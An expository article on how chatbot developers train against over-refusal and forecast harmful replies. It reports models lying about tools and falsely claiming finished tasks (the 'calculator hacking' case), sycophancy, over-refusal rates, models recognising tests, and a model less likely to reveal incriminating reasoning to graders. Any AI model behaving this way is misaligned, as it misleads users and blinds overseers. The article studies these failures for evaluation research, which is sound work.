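The first result matches what BlenderBot 3x's developers had learned from their deflections. Recruited attackers and organic users both supply few harmless requests that look dangerous, so developers often have to write or generate them to complete the training mixture.

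*The Alignment Waltz* (2025) trains a model that answers the user together with one that suggests corrections. The training data combines adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak with borderline harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a collection made to provoke over-refusal. The paper reports both how often attacks succeed and how often the system refuses harmless requests.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) examines how over-refusal depends on what a harmless request has in common with the requests a model learned to refuse. The researchers reworded parts of those training requests, first keeping every person, event and action, then removing more and more of them, to test how over-refusal changes as the resemblance fades. If resemblance is the cause, harmless examples should help most when they closely resemble the harmful ones, and adding many unrelated examples, such as questions about cooking,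 should help little.

### Safe answers without flat refusal

Even training on a perfect mixture of conversations leaves the chatbot with only two options, answering or refusing, and many requests don't fit either. Someone who asks how car thieves work may be a worried owner, a novelist or a thief, and a general answer would help the first two without helping the thief much.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how badly it can work to make a model choose between answering fully and refusing. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a request for technical details about setting off fireworks from a distance when it was worded like an engineering problem, but refused a slightly more suspicious-sounding request for the same details. It had been trained to judge the user's intention, which the wording can hide, more than the danger of its own answer.

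OpenAI changed the training for GPT-5. The model first learns from examples to answer in full, to give only general and safe information, or to decline with a reason and some alternatives. Reinforcement learning then rewards each reply according to

reward = helpfulness × safety

where both scores run from 0 to 1. Helpfulness includes useful alternatives when the request itself is off limits. With invented scores for one borderline request, the effect looks like this:

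| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Answer with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| General answer with safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

Because the developer multiplies the two scores, a response with a safety score of zero scores zero overall, however helpful it is, while a flat refusal still scores very low. If the developer added the scores instead, the dangerous instructions would score 1.0 and the flat refusal 1.1, almost the same. If a user states a clear intention to hurt someone, OpenAI's policy is to refuse even general information.

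To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, which differ in many ways besides safety training. People rated replies to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Model | Replies rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, trained to refuse | 87% | 30% |
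| Smaller model, new method | 90% | 53% |
| o3, trained to refuse | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5, new method | 90% | 56% |

The first pair is the fairer comparison, and it shows a clear gain in helpfulness with no loss of safety. Failures also became milder. Among unsafe replies to 620 prompts related to biological risks, an AI grader classed 42.7% of o3's and 14.7% of GPT-5's as moderately or highly harmful. Again, the two models differ in more than their safety training.

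There is less evidence on over-refusal. Yuan and colleagues also had an AI grader score helpfulness from 1 to 4 on about 9,000 ChatGPT prompts. In the controlled comparison, the score rose by more than a point for malicious requests but only slightly for harmless ones. A flat refusal earns 1 and a refusal with safety advice earns 2, so much of the gain on malicious requests may come from refusals that add advice. The small gain on harmless requests is better evidence about over-refusal, but the main results do not give the share of harmless requests that each model refused. The new method was slightly less safe in one area, malicious requests for help with illicit acts, though the researchers think the extra failures were probably minor.

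These test prompts are organic data, so they are more realistic than requests written for a benchmark. But they are not a sample of ordinary use, because OpenAI selected prompts on safety-related subjects: illicit acts, sexual content, hate and private information. The results do not directly measure how the method handles delusion or emotional reliance, where the user may not be asking for anything forbidden.

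Developers can also try to improve refusals without retraining the model. *ALTSTEER* (2026) adjusts the model's internal activity while it writes. The method is meant to leave the decision to refuse unchanged and steer the rest of the reply towards an explanation and constructive alternatives.

### Learning from what users write next

Real conversations can also supply the training signal. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on conversations from WildChat. In about 27% of users' messages, they found someone trying again with feedback, such as a correction or a request for more detail. They used these messages in four steps:

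1. Find a reply that the user wanted improved.
2. Have the model rewrite it, using the user's feedback.
3. Discard the rewrite if a reward model scores it below the original, or if it fails other quality checks.
4. Train the model to prefer the rewrite to the original.

The last step uses direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of replies. Let *g* be the logarithm of how much likelier the good reply has become since training began, and *b* the same for the bad reply. The loss is

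log(1 + e^(−β(*g* − *b*)))

where β sets how strongly the difference counts. At the start both replies are as likely as before, so *g* and *b* are zero and the loss is 0.69. If the good reply becomes twice as likely and the bad one half as likely, the loss with β at 1 falls to 0.22. The formula has the same shape as the Cringe loss, but it compares two whole replies, so the developer needs a better reply for every bad one. The user's feedback helps to produce it.

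An AI judge preferred the original Llama model's replies over ChatGPT's old replies 32.5% of the time. For the trained model, the figure was 52.0%. Ten people compared the trained model with the original Llama and chose the trained one in 72.6% of cases. Training on data from 1,268 users gave better results than training on the same amount of data from ten users.

Nearly all of the benefit depended on filtering. Training improved the judge's verdict by 2.5 points without the quality checks and by 23.4 points with them. BlenderBot 3x had shown the same pattern two years earlier, when users' raw ratings added little and a reward model's labels added a lot. In both cases, the public supplied the conversations, but a model trained on other people's judgments selected which ones to use for training.

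Jin and colleagues tested personalisation, instruction-following and reasoning, but their main experiments did not measure safety or over-refusal, so the gains could hide a loss in either. A user who answers a justified refusal with "just tell me" is also trying again with feedback, and a rewrite that complies might well look like an improvement. The method also trains the model on a summary of each user's preferences, which could reward agreeing with users who mainly want agreement. The worry is reasonable, because in Meta's experiment with heart reactions the safety score fell as the reward for hearts grew.

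*WildReward* (2026) trains reward models on real conversations and tries to account for angry reactions to refusals. A language model first sorts users' follow-up messages by how satisfied they seem. A separate check then looks for refusals and marks them as correct if the request was harmful or sensitive, or as false refusals if it was harmless. This lets a developer avoid penalizing the chatbot for refusing a dangerous request, while still learning from users who had good reason to be annoyed.

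The check is based on the request and does not measure the quality of the refusal. Its list of harmful or sensitive subjects includes self-harm, illegal acts and violence. If a chatbot told a suicidal user only that it could not help, the check would probably mark the refusal as correct.

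## Testing whether harm in real use has fallen

After safety training, a developer has to test whether the chatbot does less harm, and the result can depend on which conversations the test uses. In the 2020 tests, for example, the original BlenderBot looked safe in friendly chats, where 1.8% of its replies were flagged, but not in adversarial ones, where only 55% were judged safe.

Part of that gap may exist because a classifier checked one set of replies and people checked the other. In a fairer comparison in 2021, Dinan and colleagues gave five bots 180 inputs from each of four sources and checked every reply with a list of offensive words, a safety classifier and the Perspective toxicity detector. The table gives the share of replies that at least one of these tools flagged.

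| Bot | Friendly chats | Twitter posts | Offensive messages | BAD conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot, small version | 1.1% | 16.7% | 18.9% | 19.4% |
| BlenderBot, large version | 2.8% | 15.0% | 28.3% | 23.3% |
| Kuki, a mostly rule-based bot | 6.1% | 9.4% | 26.7% | 9.4% |
| DialoGPT | 8.9% | 13.3% | 44.4% | 19.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12.8% | 11.1% | 40.6% | 36.1% |

The large BlenderBot, the bot from the 2020 tests, had a rate eight times as high in BAD conversations as in friendly chats, even with the same tools throughout. The two BlenderBots also looked safest in friendly chats but least safe on Twitter posts, though only 13 replies separated the best and worst bots on those posts. BlenderBot had trained on friendly chats of the same kind, so the friendly-chat test partly measured how well it had learned to imitate them.

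The tools also missed many unsafe messages. They flagged 23% of the large BlenderBot's replies in the BAD conversations, while people judged 45% of them unsafe. On a separate sample of 500 BAD messages, the most sensitive of the three tools caught only 49% of the unsafe ones.

None of the four sources consists of organic conversations with a chatbot, so the table can't show which bot would do the least harm on a public website. A developer could release the new model and count its bad replies, but some users would already have received them. What users talk about also changes. When OpenAI tracked failures in its GPT-5 models week by week, the rate of a typical failure varied more while one model was in service than from one model to the next. OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this variation. Still, a developer who compared rates before and after a release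 could easily credit the new model with an improvement that came from a change in what users talked about.

### Replaying real conversations

Deployment simulation reduces this problem by giving the new model conversations that people have already had with the old one. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams and colleagues set out five steps:

1. Pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
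2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of failure that nobody was tracking, and add any to the list.
4. Fix the instructions for the AI grader, have it count each kind of failure, and record the rates as forecasts.
5. After release, use the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecasts.

In the conversation with the man who lost his job, the simulation would keep everything up to his remark that his family would be better off without him, then replace the old reply about the family's budget with one from the new model. One reply proves little, but the share of bad replies across hundreds of thousands of conversations is an estimate of how often the new model will fail.

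The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4 they forecast 20 kinds of failure. Eleven involved disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm, and most of the others involved dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The data left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who had opted out of training, so the forecasts may not hold for them.

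### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's set of real prompts that had already led a model to misbehave. Across three model releases, 13 rates of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), while Challenging Prompts predicted 7 (54%), about the rate expected by chance.

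Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism. No model had produced any extremist content on those prompts, so the test predicted no change each time. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in nine of the ten remaining cases and Challenging Prompts in seven. When small changes are counted as well as large ones, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16. The simulation still did better, but by a smaller margin than in the headline figures.

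The simulation also forecasts actual rates. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7. The next table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies.

| Kind of failure | Previous model's rate | Forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
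| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's forecast for violent wrongdoing was exactly right, but it had suggested a slight fall in replies that encouraged unhealthy emotional reliance, and the rate of those replies rose two and a half times. The method's best-known result, the 92% figure, leaves out emotional reliance and mental health because Challenging Prompts had no comparable tests for them. These are two of the harms that ordinary users are most likely to meet without provoking the chatbot.

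A developer could also make a forecast for free by assuming that the new model will fail as often as the last one. The researchers had registered in advance how they would compare this guess with the simulation. If a forecast gives a failure the probability *p*, and graders then find *K* failures in *N* replies, its score is

−(*K* × log(*p*) + (*N* − *K*) × log(1 − *p*)) / *N*

A lower score is better. Averaged over all 20 kinds of failure, the simulation did no better than the free guess. The *p*-value was 0.66, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two-thirds of the time.

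The score gives most weight to large errors on common failures, so a few of them decided the result. The simulation forecast the rise in lying about tools very well, but it put fabricated facts at 127 per 100,000 when the true rate was 322 and the previous rate was 268. These two results almost cancelled out, and the simulation's error on calculator hacking helped decide the result. Over the eleven kinds of disallowed content, the two methods scored nearly the same.

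The simulation was more useful for failures whose rates changed more. It came closer than the baseline guess for eight of the 11 failures whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine whose rates changed less. Before a release, however, the developer doesn't know which rates will change, so a forecast of a large rise could be a real warning or an error in the simulation.

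The researchers registered one set of forecasts before GPT-5.4's release. They then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April 2026, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The comparison with Challenging Prompts gave a *p*-value of 0.13 for the first set and 0.006 for the second. The team then found an error that had made Challenging Prompts look worse than it was, and correcting it raised the second value to 0.047. The researchers say this last result does not count as confirmation because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

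### One forecast wrong by a factor of 21

Calculator hacking is when a model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. It first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers later replayed conversations with that model and found that their automated search for new failures would have caught the behavior before release. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

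To find the source of such errors, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would have matched the real service's rates. The differences showed that most of the largest errors came from the simulated setting rather than from changes in what users asked. Without the errors from the setting, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. OpenAI suspects the main cause was a difference between the simulation software and the software that runs ChatGPT, and has since fixed that difference.

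Tools are harder to imitate. A model that searches the web or edits files needs something to respond to it, but giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. For coding tasks, OpenAI uses another language model to simulate the tools. It tried this on about 120,000 tasks from its own staff and asked a grader to pick out the real run from each pair. At first the grader mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code, a record of past tool responses and a read-only network connection, the figure rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

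### What newer system cards report

OpenAI now includes simulations in some of its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that 17.8% of the model's replies to Challenging Prompts broke the harassment policy, but warns that error rates on these prompts don't represent average traffic. The simulation estimated a rate of 0.056% for ordinary use without ChatGPT's other safeguards, more than 300 times lower.

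Changes in scores on Challenging Prompts can also be misleading. GPT-5.5's score on hate fell from 94.3% safe to 86.8%, but OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate hateful text, and its policy allows such translations.

In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about as much disallowed content overall as GPT-5.5. Unsafe replies about mental health would fall by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%, while disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07%. Only these two changes were statistically significant. At the lenient threshold OpenAI used, about one in ten unchanged rates would appear to have changed, so one of the two could be due to chance.

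Comparing forecasts from different cards is risky because the developer may have changed the simulation between them. OpenAI did so between its April card, which put harassment at 56 replies per 100,000 for GPT-5.5, and its July card, which put it at 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI ran both models through the new version, it found no significant change in harassment, even though the July figure was 85% lower. The new version reproduced GPT-5.5's real rates with a median error of 1.2-fold, but OpenAI could no longer fairly check the forecasts it had made for GPT-5.5 in April. Step five of the method, checking the forecast after release, requires the developer to use the same measurement for the forecast and the check.

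OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 coding tasks from the company's own staff, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. If the grader relies on that reasoning, flags could have fallen partly because misconduct became harder to detect.

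### Evaluation awareness

A chatbot that recognises a test may behave better during it than it would with real users. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". It is a particular problem for invented scenarios, because a model may pass by reacting to signs of a test that are absent from real conversations.

Williams and colleagues looked for it in GPT-5.2. They had a separate copy of the model classify whole conversations as real use or tests. They also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for remarks that someone was testing its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) and for any mention of how people might grade or monitor it.

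| Source of conversations | Classified as a test | Mentions an alignment test | Reasons about grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The tests for scheming check whether a model secretly works against its instructions, and those for reward hacking check whether it games its grading. The classifier usually recognised tests by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". Conversations from ordinary users lack most of these clues because nobody wrote them as tests. Many of the real conversations that the classifier mistook for tests came from people informally trying out the model or seeking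 help with schoolwork.

The simulation closely resembled real use on all three measures, which makes it less likely that its forecasts reflect a model behaving well because it recognised a test. But the comparison doesn't include chats with recruited attackers, and a skilled red-teamer who builds up to a request over several messages might be much harder to recognise as a test than a coding exercise. Challenging Prompts, which came from real users, should also contain few signs of being a test, so evaluation awareness probably doesn't explain why it predicted changes badly.

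### WildChat as a substitute for private data

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll tested whether they could use WildChat, a collection of chats that users had agreed to share, instead. They had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations and checked how well the failure rates predicted those in real ChatGPT use. The typical error was about threefold, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. Williams and colleagues compared the two sources on three of the models and found an average error of 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent ChatGPT conversations.

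That is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old. GPT-5.1 even showed calculator hacking on WildChat at a rate similar to its rate in real use. WildChat is much less useful for telling whether a new model has improved. When the researchers used it to predict which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outside group could use WildChat to learn which failures are common, but should be cautious about concluding from it that one of them has become rarer.

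Outsiders usually can't see a model's chain of thought either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for dishonesty and similar failures only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

The predictions were worst for six failures connected with agentic work, in which a model uses tools or carries out long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the other failures. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 3.6-fold average, which covers these six and only two others. A few very low rates may have inflated the ratio. Predictions for the six were also significantly worse in a separate statistical test, so the weakness is probably real even if its size is uncertain. It is also unsurprising, because most WildChat conversations are short and involve no tools.

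Public conversations can also be used to compare companies, which never see one another's private data. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to mark any reply it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for synthetic audits, in which one model plays out risky scenarios with another over many turns. The two rankings were almost the same, with a Spearman correlation of 0.973. For *n* models without ties, the formula is

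ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings. With 11 models, a correlation of 0.973 is what one would get by moving a single model two places. The rankings agreed on 53 of the 55 possible pairs.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations. The hopeful one is that everyday replies reveal a general tendency that governs how a model behaves when the stakes are high. If so, an inexpensive test on ordinary chats could help predict much rarer dangers. The more cautious one is that Petri's overall score mostly reflects everyday faults, such as making things up or complying too readily, even though its designers built it to look for deception and sabotage. In that case, both tests measure ordinary quality, and the agreement between them is not evidence about serious failures.

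The agreement between the two tests doesn't show which explanation is right. Newer models tended to do better on both, so a shared trend over time could explain much of the agreement. The researchers also had to infer the names of some models in the Petri results from their release dates. The judge was an OpenAI model, which may favour OpenAI's models. Repeating the test with o3 as the judge barely changed the models' ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

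### Failures too rare to measure

Even a random sample of realistic conversations can miss rare failures. By the same 3 / *n* rule that limits what a clean sample can prove, a failure must occur in about three of every 100,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of appearing among 100,000 WildChat conversations. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would be missing from such a sample 37% of the time.

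Showing that a failure has become rarer also takes far more data than observing it once. Suppose the old model gives a dangerous reply five times in 100,000 conversations and new training halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need about 900,000 conversations for each model, enough to contain about 45 failures by the old one. For many harms in this range, a simulation with 100,000 conversations could miss a real improvement or worsening.

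Unfamiliar failures are even harder to find, since an audit may overlook a single odd reply. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice any new kind of failure that occurred at least ten times. Their sample of about 700,000 conversations again gave a limit of roughly 0.003%, but for ten cases instead of one. The audit found no new kinds of failure. The main evidence for the assumption is that the method would have caught calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, but that failure was relatively common.

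A developer can detect rarer failures by sampling risky subjects more heavily and correcting for the oversampling. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 concerns dangerous chemicals. If the new model fails in three of 100,000 such conversations, this subject contributes three failures per 100 million conversations overall. A uniform sample would need to be about 1,000 times as large to find as many. But this works only for dangers the developer already suspects, and old conversations may never reveal failures that depend on abilities only the new model has.

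Adversarial tests are therefore still necessary for rare, severe harms, partly because an attacker can keep trying. If a model resists each attempt 99% of the time and the attempts are independent, it has only about a 13% chance of resisting all of 200 attempts. When OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra against adaptive attackers, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the allowed attempts. For GPT-5.6, the company used more than 700,000 hours of computing time, measured in Nvidia A100 chips, to search automatically for attacks that would work on many different requests.

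How much weight each test deserves depends on the harm. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi welcomes OpenAI's move towards testing on real traffic, arguing that it matters little if someone can trick a model into a hateful remark as long as such remarks are rare in practice. That standard is reasonable for insults but would be a poor one for help with a biological weapon, where one good answer might be enough to cause harm.

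### Continuing conversations that had gone wrong

Anthropic also tests new models on difficult real conversations. It had newer models continue conversations, shared by users through the feedback button, about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles. Older Claude models had written the earlier replies, some of them poor. The newer model treats those replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, so changing course is harder than answering well from the start.

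The table compares the results with those from two synthetic tests. One uses single messages that show a clear risk, and the other uses longer simulated conversations. Each figure is the share of appropriate responses.

| Model | Single messages | Simulated conversations | Continued real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
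| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

Single-message tests showed almost no difference between the three models, but continuing real conversations showed a gap of 55 percentage points between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5. The simulated conversations ranked the models in the same order, so the synthetic and real test results for self-harm broadly agreed.

Synthetic and real tests disagreed about sycophancy. In synthetic audits, the three Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on both sycophancy and encouraging delusions, and they did better on Petri's measure of sycophancy than every other leading model Anthropic tested. But when they continued real conversations, Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately only 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% of the time, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 37% of the time. A close match between Petri's overall ranking and WildChat's doesn't guarantee that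 synthetic and real tests will agree about a particular harm.

The 10% is hard to interpret. Anthropic used a broad set of older conversations without selecting those in which Claude had been sycophantic, so some may have contained little to correct. The company attributes the low scores partly to a trade-off between warmth and pushing back. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, but testers sometimes found this excessive, so it reduced the tendency in Opus 4.5. Even so, Anthropic accepts that all three models have significant room for improvement.

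These results can't show how often Claude fails in ordinary use. The conversations are organic, but users chose to share them, and the test measures whether a model can recover from an earlier model's mistakes. Deployment simulation has a milder form of the same problem, because each replayed conversation contains the old model's replies. A new model that gradually encourages a lonely user to depend on it might look harmless if the simulation lets it write only one message. OpenAI tried simulating several turns in early experiments, but this did not noticeably improve its forecasts. It also runs separate mental health tests in which a simulated user reacts to each reply and the grader checks every chatbot message.

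The version of a model that people use can also differ from the one tested. Anthropic ran its tests without the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude receives on the company's website. When it released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, Anthropic found that some responses to discussions of suicide and self-harm had become worse. It largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on its website, and said it was working on a training fix for future models. A business that builds its own chatbot on the model without similar instructions may not get the same protection.
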